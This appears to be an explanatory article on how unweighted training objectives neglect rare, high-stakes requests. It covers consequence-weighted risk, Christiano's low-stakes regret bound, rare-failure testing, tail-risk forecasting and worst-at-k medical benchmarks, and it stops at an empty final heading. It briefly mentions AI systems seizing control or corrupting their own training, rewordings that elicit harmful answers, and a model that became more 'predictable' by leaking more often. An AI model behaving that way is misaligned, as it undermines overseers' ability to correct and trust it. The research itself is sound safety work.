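# How unweighted training objectives pull systems toward abundant low-stakes cases

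## What does it mean for a training objective to be unweighted?

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes the parameters until the model does well on a collection of examples, as measured by a formula called the training objective. The objective is usually the average loss over the examples, where the loss is a number that is higher the worse the model's output. Such an objective is unweighted because it counts every example equally. A bad answer to a question about pancakes adds as much to it as an equally bad answer to someone who has just taken an overdose.

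Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly from objectives like this. Most requests they receive are routine, but a small share are serious enough that a wrong answer could injure someone. Training on a plain average could produce models that handle the routine requests very well and the serious ones badly. Whether it does depends on what the average contains and on the other characteristics of the serious requests.

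### The average loss

For examples $x_1$ to $x_n$ the unweighted objective is

$$\bar{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(x_i)$$

where $L(x_i)$ is the loss on example $i$. The search for the parameters that make this average smallest goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, give the standard case for it. If the examples are independent draws from the same distribution as the cases the model will later face, the average over the examples is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss over all those cases. Somebody who only wants the lowest expected loss on the next request, whatever it turns out to be, has no reason to weight anything.

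Developers train a language model in stages, and each stage uses an average of this form. Lambert (2025) sets out the losses in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages.

In pretraining, the model processes a very large body of text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. This loss is 0 for a probability of 1, about 0.7 for a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01.

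Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same loss to example responses, so that the model learns to answer questions instead of just continuing text. Developers leave the user's prompt out of the loss because they don't need the model to predict what users will write. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) writes this loss as a plain average over the response tokens, and then as a special case of a more general loss in which each token has a coefficient. Standard SFT is unweighted in the literal sense that this coefficient is 1 for every token.

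Next comes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has two parts. People first compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A reward model, which scores responses, learns from these choices: its loss (the Bradley–Terry loss) shrinks as the preferred response's score rises above the other's, and training averages that loss over the comparisons. The language model then writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to raise

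$$\hat{J} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} R(x_i, y_i),$$

the average reward $R$ over a batch of $B$ prompts $x_i$ with responses $y_i$. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Higher is now better, but each prompt still has the same factor in front of it.

OpenAI used these steps to train InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, with some 10,000 example responses and, by Lambert's account, 31,000 prompts in the final stage. Training recipes have grown considerably since then, but their objectives are still averages. Some 2026 models start from about ten specialist models that developers train separately and then merge, and many get their reward from an automatic check of a mathematical answer or a piece of code instead of from a reward model.

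An equally weighted average could still reflect harm if the loss or reward grew with the harm. The next-token loss doesn't grow with harm, because it depends only on the probability of a token. A reward could in principle, because a designer could score a catastrophic answer at minus 5,000. But some algorithms remove differences in reward scale between prompts. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular choice for training models to reason, samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Multiplying all the rewards on one prompt by 5,000 therefore doesn't change the quantities that drive the update.

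### Equal weight for what?

The phrase "counts every example once" does not define an example. Weighting every token equally gives longer responses more weight than shorter ones, while weighting every response equally gives each token in a longer response less weight.

Lambert gives an example with two responses, one of 5 tokens and one of 10. Every token has a loss of 1 except the last in each response, which has a loss of 10. Averaging within each response and then across the two gives (2.8 + 1.9)/2 = 2.35. Averaging over all 15 tokens gives 33/15 = 2.2. The results are close, but the weights differ a lot. Under the per-response average, each response has half the weight, so a token in the short response counts twice as much as a token in the long one. Under the per-token average, all tokens count the same, so the long response has two thirds of the weight.

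In real data, lengths can differ much more than this. *LLaDA2.0-Uni* (2026), a report on a model for text and images, describes SFT samples whose lengths vary by up to two orders of magnitude. Under a per-token average, a 4,000-token piece of code has a hundred times the weight of a 40-token reply that tells someone to call an ambulance, because the weight depends on length and not on what is at stake.

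*Nemotron 3 Super* (NVIDIA, 2026) reports that a single round of supervised fine-tuning made the model markedly worse at tasks with a long input and a short output. NVIDIA split the round into two stages. The first averages the loss over all output tokens in the batch. The second averages it within each conversation and then equally across conversations, which stopped long outputs from dominating the loss. The model recovered its performance on the short-output tasks and kept its reasoning ability.

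Practitioners disagree about whether to give each response equal weight, at least in reinforcement learning. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system for reasoning models, blames the per-response average for an unhealthy growth in length. It argues that tokens in long responses have too little influence, so the model learns less from good long answers and training fails to penalise long stretches of gibberish. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, blames the per-token average for much the same symptom, arguing that it rewards length whether or not the answer is correct. These claims can't both hold in general, so Lambert's view that the best choice depends on the training setup seems safer, especially since the balance between short and long responses can flip when the software adds up gradients over several small batches before each update. *LLaDA2.0-Uni*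 uses a compromise, scaling each sample's loss by the inverse square root of the number of tokens the model has to fill in.

Comparisons raise the same issue. For InstructGPT, people ranked between 4 and 9 responses to each prompt. A ranking of 4 contains 6 pairs and a ranking of 9 contains 36, so in a plain average over pairs, one prompt could count six times as much as another. OpenAI averaged the pairs within each prompt first, mainly because the reward model overfitted otherwise.

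### Frequency, difficulty and stakes

All these choices concern length and number. To see where harm might come in, it helps to group the examples by kind. If a kind of request $k$ makes up a share $p_k$ of the data and the model's mean loss on it is $\bar{L}_k$, the unweighted objective is

$$\bar{L} = \sum_k p_k \, \bar{L}_k .$$

The frequency $p_k$ is measured in the training data. It can differ from the frequency in use because developers choose the data mixture, meaning the sources that go into a training stage and the share each one receives. For example, DeepSeek fine-tuned its R1 model on about 800,000 samples, and roughly three quarters of them were reasoning problems, a larger share than in the requests of almost any population of users.

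The difficulty of a kind of request is how much data, model capacity and training it takes to bring its loss, $\bar{L}_k$, down. An average loss can hide much of this difficulty. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) examined the loss token by token in models that had learned from long worked solutions. Most tokens were routine steps of simple arithmetic with a very low loss, and a small group of hard tokens supplied the main learning signal. Solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 gave a lower average loss than those from another source, largely because they contained more routine tokens. The two sets had similar losses on the key reasoning tokens.

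The formula has no term for stakes, meaning how much harm or benefit depends on the model's behaviour in a given case. If a wrong answer about overdoses became a thousand times more harmful, the objective would have the same value and training would produce the same model.

A uniform loss disfavours high-stakes cases only when they are also rare or hard. Whether it is safe to mix bleach with ammonia is a high-stakes question, but the answer is so common on the web that a model can learn it from a plain average loss. A uniform loss also disfavours low-stakes tasks that are rare and hard, such as writing a limerick in Latin.

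Correcting for how often a case occurs does not correct for its stakes, though engineers sometimes assume it does. *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (2026) distinguishes the two. Standard training weights all samples equally, class-balanced training gives more weight to rare classes, and the paper's own scheme gives each sample a weight of $1 + \lambda c$, where $c$ is the cost of the failure and $\lambda$ sets how much cost matters. With $\lambda = 2$ and a cost of 25 for a collision, a collision sample has about 50 times the weight of a normal one.

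### Consequence-weighted risk

Weights of this sort lead to a different average. Consequence-weighted risk multiplies each example's loss by the cost $c_i$ of an error on it:

$$R_c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i \, L(x_i).$$

When the loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, this is the average cost of the model's mistakes. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) writes the same quantity as an expectation, $\mathbb{E}[c \cdot \mathbb{1}(h(x) \neq y)]$. This averages the cost $c$ over all cases, counting it as zero where the model's answer $h(x)$ matches the right answer $y$. If every cost is 1, the result is the ordinary error rate.

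The two can diverge widely. Suppose an assistant receives 10,000 requests, of which 9,990 are routine and 10 come from people in a crisis. An error does 1 unit of harm on a routine request and 5,000 units on a crisis request. Model A gets 1% of the routine requests and 50% of the crisis requests wrong. Model B gets 2% of the routine requests and 10% of the crisis requests wrong.

| | Model A | Model B |
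|---|---|---|
| Expected errors on 9,990 routine requests | 99.9 | 199.8 |
| Expected errors on 10 crises | 5 | 1 |
| Error rate | 1.05% | 2.01% |
| Total cost of errors | about 25,100 | about 5,200 |

B's error rate is nearly twice A's, but A's weighted error is almost five times B's. The crises make up 0.1% of the unweighted sum and 83% of the weighted one. The result doesn't depend on the weight being as high as 5,000. B makes 99.9 more routine errors than A and 4 fewer errors in crises, so B has the lower weighted error whenever a crisis error counts more than about 25 times as much as a routine one.

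That helps, because nobody can look up how much harm a mishandled crisis does. *Imbalanced classification* (2020), a review of methods for data in which one class is much larger than another, says that putting values on costs is sometimes difficult or even immoral. It describes a workaround that sets the cost of an error on the common class at 1 and the cost of an error on the rare class at the ratio of their sizes. Here the ratio would be 999, which is enough to put B ahead. But 999 measures only rarity, so the 10 rare requests would have received the same weight if they had been for Latin limericks.

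Classifiers trained on real datasets don't always behave like model A. Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, divide the cost of a model's errors by the largest cost they could have had, which puts the result on the same scale as the error rate. On this measure, model A would score 42% and model B 9%. A standard classifier of toxic online comments had an error rate of 5.3% but a cost-weighted error of 1.8%. The figures were 21.7% and 14.8% for predicting high blood pressure from survey data, and 11.7% and 10.4% for telling wild plants from cultivated ones in photographs. All three classifiers were trained without weights, but they did better on high-cost examples than on low-cost ones because the high-cost examples were also the clear-cut ones.

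Much of this follows from how Kang and Mussmann scored the seriousness of errors. For the comments, they used the annotators' votes, treating an error as serious if everyone had agreed on the comment and minor if the panel had split. That is reasonable for borderline rudeness, but it would go badly wrong for a vague message from someone who is suicidal, which might split a panel and still be the most harmful item in the dataset to misread. They warn that treating errors on ambiguous cases as minor could excuse poor performance on groups whose views are underrepresented among the annotators. So the low figures are not evidence that unweighted training handles emergencies well.

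Kang and Mussmann show that an example's difficulty and frequency do not always indicate its stakes. In the toxic comment data, the rarer class tended to contain the lower-stakes examples. When they ranked methods by cost-weighted error and then by a common score that puts extra emphasis on catching the rarer class, the two rankings were almost uncorrelated (0.02).

Suppose the 10,000-request example also included a model C that gets every request right. No set of positive weights could rank another model above it. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) makes a related point about detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays, supposing that missing a case is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The choice of training loss can matter only when learning is imperfect, because users of a system that learned perfectly would only have to adjust its predictions after training to account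 for that difference. We have to choose between A and B only because too few parameters, too few examples of crises, too little training time or some other limit keeps both from matching C.

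## When is good average behaviour enough?

Model A's problem in the last example would hardly matter for some tasks. If a model sorts holiday photos, no single mistake does much damage, and the developer can retrain the model when the mistakes become annoying. The average error is then a fair summary of how well it works. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, defined this kind of situation more precisely and used the definition to work out when developers can rely on averages.

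### Christiano's low-stakes setting

Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if a small number of decisions never matters much. People then care only about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. This excludes, for example, situations where AI systems could quickly seize control from people or corrupt their own training.

In such a setting, the developer doesn't have to anticipate difficult cases. When a new kind of request appears, the model may handle it badly until the developer retrains it on those requests. Each mistake in the meantime does little harm, so the total harm is small.

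Christiano states the goal as a bound. Suppose the system makes $T$ decisions. Let $\rho$ be the most that any one decision can change the expected utility, if the system behaves well afterwards. Let $k$ be the delay before retraining, counted in decisions, so that the developer can train on everything up to decision $t$ before the system makes decision $t+k$. The goal is a total utility within

$$O(\rho k \sqrt{T})$$

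of what an aligned model would achieve, meaning a model that does what people want. The $O$ leaves out a constant factor. Spread over all $T$ decisions, the permitted shortfall is about $\rho k/\sqrt{T}$ each, which shrinks towards zero the longer the system is in use.

If the constant factor is 1 and an assistant answers a million routine requests worth 1 unit each, with a delay of 100 requests, the bound is $1 \times 100 \times 1{,}000 = 100{,}000$, or 10% of the value at stake. If one request in a thousand is instead a crisis worth 5,000 units, as in the earlier example, the value at stake rises to about 6 million and the bound rises to 500 million. A model could then fail on every request and still stay within the bound. The bound would fall below the value at stake only after about 7 billion requests.

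If one decision could destroy everything of value, $\rho$ would equal the total value, and the bound would allow a loss of at least that much for any $k$ and $T$, so no number of requests would be enough. The product $\rho k$ is roughly the damage a system can do before anyone corrects it, so the bound is useful only when that damage is small compared with what is at stake.

The argument for the bound splits the total shortfall into one term per decision. Let $U_t(y)$ be the expected utility if the system gives output $y$ at step $t$ and behaves perfectly from then on. The shortfall is the sum of $U_t(y^*_t) - U_t(y_t)$ over all steps, where $y_t$ is the system's output and $y^*_t$ is the aligned model's. This sum is called regret. For models that learn from one decision after another by gradient descent, the standard training method, regret provably grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$.

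However, the proof requires a convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl, so going downhill always leads to the lowest point. Neural networks don't have convex losses. Christiano acknowledges this and argues that the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find, since poor optimisation holds back aligned and misaligned models alike. That is a reasonable heuristic, but it doesn't show that the model is as good as an experienced nurse who could do the job instead.

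Christiano also holds that low stakes don't guarantee safety. If there were so many safeguards that every big change took thousands of small steps, no single decision could do much harm, but things could still get worse step by step if people didn't understand what the AI was doing. Retraining wouldn't help because nobody would recognise the mistakes.

The loss in Christiano's argument measures utility, but language models are trained on next-token loss, which doesn't. A good average on that unweighted objective therefore doesn't satisfy the bound, even where the stakes are low enough for the bound to be useful.

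*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The argument works only when stakes are low, meaning that it would take many bad actions to cause an unacceptable outcome. When stakes are higher, it also can't support the claim that the error rate will stay the same throughout deployment, because developers can no longer rely on continued training to correct the system.

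Hardly any single chatbot conversation matters to society as a whole, and developers retrain their models often. But later retraining can't help someone who has just taken an overdose and asks a chatbot for help. Developers need to know the failure rate on such requests before release.

### How many tests does it take to rule out a rare failure?

Model B, the better of the two earlier models, mishandled one crisis in ten, or one request in 10,000 overall. A test on 10,000 random requests would have a 37% chance of containing no mishandled crisis.

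More generally, if a model fails on a fraction $p$ of requests, it passes $n$ independent tests with probability $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, which gives $p \approx 3/n$. This result is called the rule of three. After $n$ tests without a failure, the failure rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, meaning that a model with a higher failure rate would have had at least a 95% chance of failing one or more of the tests. To show that a model fails less than once in 100,000 requests, a developer needs about 300,000 tests without a failure. If the model fails one test, the bound rises to about $4.7/n$, and the developer needs about 470,000 tests to support the same claim.

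These tests have to come from the same distribution as the requests in deployment. Answering 300,000 pancake questions correctly is no evidence of how a model handles overdoses. Even with random sampling, if 0.1% of requests were crises, 300,000 requests would include only about 300 crises, and handling all of those correctly would show only that the model mishandles fewer than 1% of crises.

A low failure rate can also produce many failures when a model is heavily used. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that fails once in a million queries will fail about once a day if it receives a million queries a day. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that ChatGPT receives billions of health messages a week. At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, every billion messages would produce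 10,000 failures.

Heavy traffic provides a large enough sample from the right distribution, but only after release. OpenAI runs automated monitors on health conversations and reports that the share of responses with a possible factual problem fell by 71% in relative terms in two months. Measuring real requests and improving the model is close to what Christiano recommends for low stakes. But this share counts serious and trivial errors alike, so it could have fallen mainly because the model made fewer harmless slips.

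Asking each test question once also misses some failures, because a language model chooses its words partly at random. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five small open models, without any tricks to bypass their safety training. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each once with the randomness turned off. When it answered each 10,000 times with the randomness on, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

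The wording of a request made a large difference too. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without changing its meaning. For a question about how to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful answer was about 1 in 8 million for the original wording and 28% for the worst rewrite. A test on one wording can therefore be a poor guide to how the model handles others.

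### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to use far fewer tests by learning more from each one. For each query, they measured the probability that the model would give a harmful response, which they call the elicitation probability, rather than only recording whether a response was harmful. Two queries that both get a safe answer can have very different elicitation probabilities, such as one in a billion and one in a thousand.

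They then looked at how the highest of these probabilities grow with the number of queries. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that for many distributions $-\log Q(n)$ follows a power law in $n$, so each tenfold increase in $n$ multiplies $-\log Q(n)$ by the same factor.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above $10^{-6}$ and one in 1,000 has one above $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third, to 2.7, one query in 10,000 will have a probability above about 1 in 460. If it shrinks by a third again, to 1.8, one query in 100,000 will have a probability above about 1 in 60. To apply this to real data, Jones and colleagues fitted a straight line to the ten highest values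 of $-\log(-\log p)$, where $p$ is the elicitation probability, and extended it.

In the main experiment, researchers had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured how likely several Claude models were to respond with a particular sentence of instructions. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries.

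Of the forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the truth. Over the whole experiment, 72% were, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the transformed scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method based on the highest scores. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous because they make a model look safer than it is.

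Jones and colleagues drew the test queries and the simulated deployment queries from the same source, and did not study what happens when the two differ. They also tested deployments at most a thousand times as large as the test set, while a popular chatbot may receive billions of requests.

The method did worse on messages from real users. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested it on toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and scored each prompt by the probability that the response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen for its large error, they used 250 prompts to predict the highest score among 2,050 others, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

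According to Schwarzer and Niekum, some of the error is noise and some comes from the shape of the tail, the small fraction of cases with the worst outcomes. Forecasts can also be much too low when deployment includes a rare kind of request that is missing from the test set, because the line then describes only the common kinds. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, the same model generated all the queries about a substance from the same instruction, which may be why only about a third of their forecasts were too low. Forecasting is harder for a general chatbot, because its responses to questions about recipes and homework may carry almost no information about how it responds to an overdose, and no way of drawing the line can make up for that.

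Schwarzer and Niekum therefore train the model to make the forecasts more accurate. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks far less likely. But the training needs a safeguard, because a model can become more predictable by failing more often. In a run without the safeguard, the error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest probability of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%.

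Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate the probability of any harmful answer, instead of one fixed sentence. From 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests, they accurately predicted how likely the worst of the other 70% was to exceed a given level of risk. But they split the requests at random, so most of the original questions probably had rewordings in both parts. That makes the task much easier than predicting the response to an untested kind of request.

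### Scoring the worst of several answers

Another way to look past the average is to have a model answer each question several times and keep only the worst score. OpenAI did this in HealthBench (2025), a test with 5,000 realistic health conversations. GPT-4.1 grades the responses against some 48,000 criteria, according to The Decoder. TechRound reported that when a model answered the same question 16 times, its worst score could be a third below its average. OpenAI's o3 model averaged 0.60, and a drop of that size would take that score down to 0.40.

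This measure is called worst-at-k. For $M$ questions it is

$$\text{worst-at-}k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbb{E}\left[\min(s_{j1}, \dots, s_{jk})\right],$$

where $s_{j1}$ to $s_{jk}$ are the scores of $k$ random answers to question $j$. With $k = 1$ it is the ordinary average.

Later studies found larger drops. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs*, wrote 2,069 clinical questions and weighted them from 1 to 5 by clinical severity. Six models scored 57.2% on average, and performance dropped by 13.3% in high-risk scenarios. For the journal version, *A novel evaluation benchmark for medical LLMs illuminating safety and effectiveness*, each model answered 60 of the questions ten times. By $k = 10$, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-235B had lost two thirds of their score, and DeepSeek-R1 had dropped to about 0.4 from between 0.6 and 0.8. MedGPT did best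 but lost about a third. Its maker, Medlinker, led the study, so there is reason for some caution about the ranking.

*Bridging the Knowledge-Action Gap by Evaluating LLMs in Dynamic Dental Clinical Scenarios* (2026) applied the measure to newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, using 74 dental cases with ten attempts at each. All the scores fell as $k$ rose, which was expected because taking more answers can never improve the worst one. The fall was smallest for multiple-choice questions and largest for conversations in which the model had to question a simulated patient.

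Worst-at-k measures how consistent a model is, not how well it handles rare cases. Suppose one model has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, while another always gets the same 90% of questions right and the rest wrong. Both average 0.90. At $k = 16$, the first model scores $0.9^{16}$, or about 0.19, and the second still scores 0.90, even if the questions it always gets wrong are the ones about overdoses. *CARM* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning that uses a similar measure, warns against interpreting that measure as robustness to new kinds of input.

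Real models fall between the two. In *PhysicianBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that work with electronic health records, GPT-5.5 completed 46.3% of the tasks on a single attempt and 28.0% on all three attempts. If every task had been equally difficult and the attempts independent, it would have completed only about 10% of them on all three. So the model could do some tasks reliably and usually failed at others.

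The most serious errors can be especially consistent. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) found that these errors were concentrated in a small set of questions, on which many models chose the same dangerous answer. For several questions, the rate of high-risk errors stayed above 60% when averaged over six ways of using the models, some of which included reference material. Repeating a question adds little when most of the answers are already wrong. Because worst-at-k weights every question equally, a few such questions barely affect the total.

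Reporting results on high-stakes questions separately is more useful than reporting only an average. OpenAI did so in a chart for GPT-5. On a difficult set of health conversations, the older o1 model had a slightly lower rate of inaccuracies than o3, at 11.1% against 12.9%. But in urgent situations, o1 had an error rate of 18.5%, compared with 3.4% for o3 and 0.4% for GPT-5 with extended reasoning.

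However, each separate figure needs to be based on enough cases. In *HealthBench-Psych*, Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on the 610 HealthBench conversations about mental health, with one response per conversation. Only 19 of the conversations were mainly about suicide or self-harm. A model that handled all 19 perfectly could still fail in about one such conversation in seven.

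## Does a uniform loss favour frequent and easy examples?

Separate scores for high-stakes questions show whether a model handles them worse than routine ones, but not whether the unweighted objective is the cause. A uniform loss could put rare or difficult cases at a disadvantage if the model runs out of capacity for them, learns them too slowly, or learns an easier pattern that fits nearly all the data. Researchers have tested each possibility, mostly on models much smaller than those used in current chatbots.

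### Competition for capacity

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) studied how much of the training data a set of facts must make up before a model learns it. They invented 320,000 people, gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer, and turned these details into short biographies. They mixed the biographies with web text and trained Pythia models on the mixture. To test a model, they gave it the start of a sentence, such as the words before someone's birthplace, and checked whether it filled in the right answer.

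A model with 70 million parameters, trained on 32 billion tokens, got these results:

| Share of biographies in the data | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

Random guessing would get 0.4% right, so at a share of 20% the model had learned nothing about these people. Gu and colleagues then trained it for 16 times as long at that share, until it had seen each biography about 3,000 times, but its accuracy stayed near zero.

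The model had enough capacity to store the biographies. Their random details come to about 46 bits per person, or 15 million bits in all. Gu and colleagues cite evidence that a model can store about two bits per parameter, which would give this one a capacity of 140 million bits. In another set of runs, they kept the number of passes through the biographies constant and varied only their share. The model answered 0.5% of the questions correctly at a share of 20%, 40% at a share of 40%, and 87% at a share of 80%. The biographies were just as good and repeated just as often at the lowest share, but they made up too little of the average loss.

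A 410-million-parameter model trained with 1.28 million biographies behaved similarly. It learned almost nothing at shares up to 30% and got about 80% right at 40%. Thresholds also appeared for simple procedures, such as calculating the slope of a line through two points, so they are not limited to memorised facts.

Gu and colleagues compare the model to someone packing a knapsack, who picks the items that are worth the most for the space they take up. For a model, an item's worth is how much it lowers the average loss. Suppose one more unit of capacity would lower the loss on biographies by 0.03 or the loss on web text by 0.01. If biographies make up a share $r$ of the data and web text the rest, the average loss would fall by $0.03r$ or $0.01(1-r)$. When biographies are 20% of the data, these reductions are 0.006 and 0.008, so the capacity goes to web text. At 30%, they are 0.009 and 0.007,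 so it goes to biographies.

The switch is abrupt because learning web text has diminishing returns and learning the biographies doesn't. A model first learns the common words and grammar of web text, and each later refinement reduces the loss by less. The biographies all appear equally often, so a bit of information about any person reduces the loss by the same amount. The best use of capacity is to improve on web text until the next refinement would help less than learning a biography, and then to learn biographies until none are left. A small model runs out of capacity before it reaches the switch, so it learns none of the biographies.

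To work out where the point lies, Gu and colleagues assume that the loss on web text falls with capacity $M$ as $C + A M^{-\alpha}$, where $C$, $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants. One more unit of capacity then lowers it by $\alpha A M^{-\alpha-1}$. Setting this equal to the value of a fact gives the lowest frequency at which a fact is worth learning:

$$f_{\text{threshold}} \propto \frac{1}{M^{\alpha+1}}.$$

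They checked this with a mixture that was only 1% biographies, some of which appeared much more often than others. For each model size, they found the frequency at which accuracy dropped below 80%. This threshold fell as a power of model size, with an exponent of 1.15, fairly close to the predicted 1.28. At that rate, a model ten times as large can learn facts about 14 times as rare.

The threshold applies to how often each fact appears, so the 30% in the first experiment is not a general minimum for a dataset. With 3,200 people instead of 320,000, each person would appear 100 times as often at the same share, and the theoretical threshold would be about 0.4%. A short list of emergency instructions therefore needs a much smaller share of the data than an encyclopaedia of rare diseases.

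Like the average loss it comes from, this threshold takes no account of stakes.

### Making rare facts worth learning

One remedy is to raise the share of the data that contains the rare facts, but that takes capacity and training away from everything else. When Gu and colleagues raised the share of biographies to 30% for the 410-million-parameter model, its average accuracy on five general tasks fell by about two percentage points, and it still hadn't learned the biographies. They proposed two ways to make each fact more frequent without raising the share.

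One remedy is to leave some of the facts out of training. When biographies made up 20% of the training data, the model got 0.4% of the answers right with all 1.28 million biographies. With a random 720,000 of them, it got 40% right, which is equivalent to knowing about 290,000 people completely. With 800,000, it got only 1.2% right, because each biography again appeared too rarely.

A model trained on a thinned-out dataset has no information about the people who were left out. This hardly matters when the people are invented, but a developer thinning out a medical dataset would have to decide which facts to drop. They could account for stakes without changing the loss by keeping the dangerous drug interactions and dropping the harmless ones.

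The other remedy is to repeat the facts in a more compact form. Gu and colleagues reduced real Wikipedia biographies to single lines, each with a name, a birth date and an occupation, and added these lines to the full texts while keeping the total share at 10%. The model learned about four times as many facts as before when the short lines amounted to 10% of the length of the full biographies, and about 20 times as many when they amounted to 30%. The lines had only doubled and tripled the frequency of the facts, respectively, so a modest increase can have a large effect near the threshold.

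*Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026), a theoretical paper on why models make things up, cites similar evidence that pruning some of the training data helps a model make better use of its limited capacity for facts.

### Slow learning of rare words

Even a model with plenty of capacity can miss rare cases if training ends before it has learned them. Plain gradient descent changes each parameter in proportion to its gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to that parameter. If a parameter affects only one word, its gradient in an unweighted average loss is proportional to how often that word occurs.

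Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, illustrate this with a simple problem in which each word $k$ has a frequency $\pi_k$ and its own parameter. At each step, the distance between this parameter and its best value shrinks by a factor of

$$1 - \eta\,\pi_k,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. If the most common word makes up 10% of the text, a step size of 10 corrects its parameter in one step, and a much larger one would make training unstable. For a word that makes up 0.001% of the text, the same step size removes only 0.01% of the error at a time. After 1,000 steps, about 90% of the error would remain.

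They found the same pattern in a real model. They trained the smallest version of GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles and sorted the words into groups from common to rare, each making up about a tenth of the text. Gradient descent made little or no progress on the rarest groups, while Adam, the usual algorithm for training language models, made progress on all of them. Adam divides each parameter's gradient by its typical recent size, which largely cancels the effect of frequency.

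Kunstner and colleagues tested whether the imbalance was the cause by adding about 10,000 new classes, with five images each, to a dataset of handwritten digits. These rare classes made up half of the resulting data. Gradient descent had learned the original digits without difficulty but barely learned the new classes, while Adam did learn them. Giving rare classes a larger weight in the loss helped gradient descent.

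Slow progress on rare words is easy to notice because these words together make up enough of the text to keep the average loss high. Crises make up too small a share of requests to have the same effect.

Kunstner and Bach (2025) later made the comparison more precise in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, which analyses a simple model that predicts each word from the one before. They assumed that word frequencies follow Zipf's law, in which the second most common word is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. The number of steps gradient descent needs to get close to the best solution then grows almost in proportion to the size of the vocabulary. For sign descent, a simplified version of Adam that moves every parameter by the same amount, the number grows only with the square root, which makes sign descent about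 100 times faster for typical vocabularies. But sign descent scales worse than gradient descent if the frequencies fall off more steeply than in Zipf's law.

Muon, a newer algorithm, can learn rare facts better than Adam. It treats a layer's parameters as a matrix and makes the update equally large in every independent direction. In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent, Adam and Muon to train a 160-million-parameter model to answer questions about more than 200,000 invented people, some of whom appeared far more often than others. All three algorithms did well on the people who appeared most often. Gradient descent did poorly on the rare ones, and Muon learned these faster and more evenly than Adam. Wang and colleagues also proved, for a one-layer model, that Adam can learn facts very unevenly if their internal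 representations overlap in certain ways, whereas Muon learns them evenly regardless of the overlap.

So slow learning of rare words is largely a weakness of plain gradient descent, which developers of language models no longer use. But a better algorithm doesn't change which solution has the lowest average loss, so it can't do much about a shortage of capacity. It could also work against a deliberate correction, because in the simple problem with one parameter per word, sign descent would cancel a consequence weight just as it cancels frequency.

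### Easy patterns that hide harder ones

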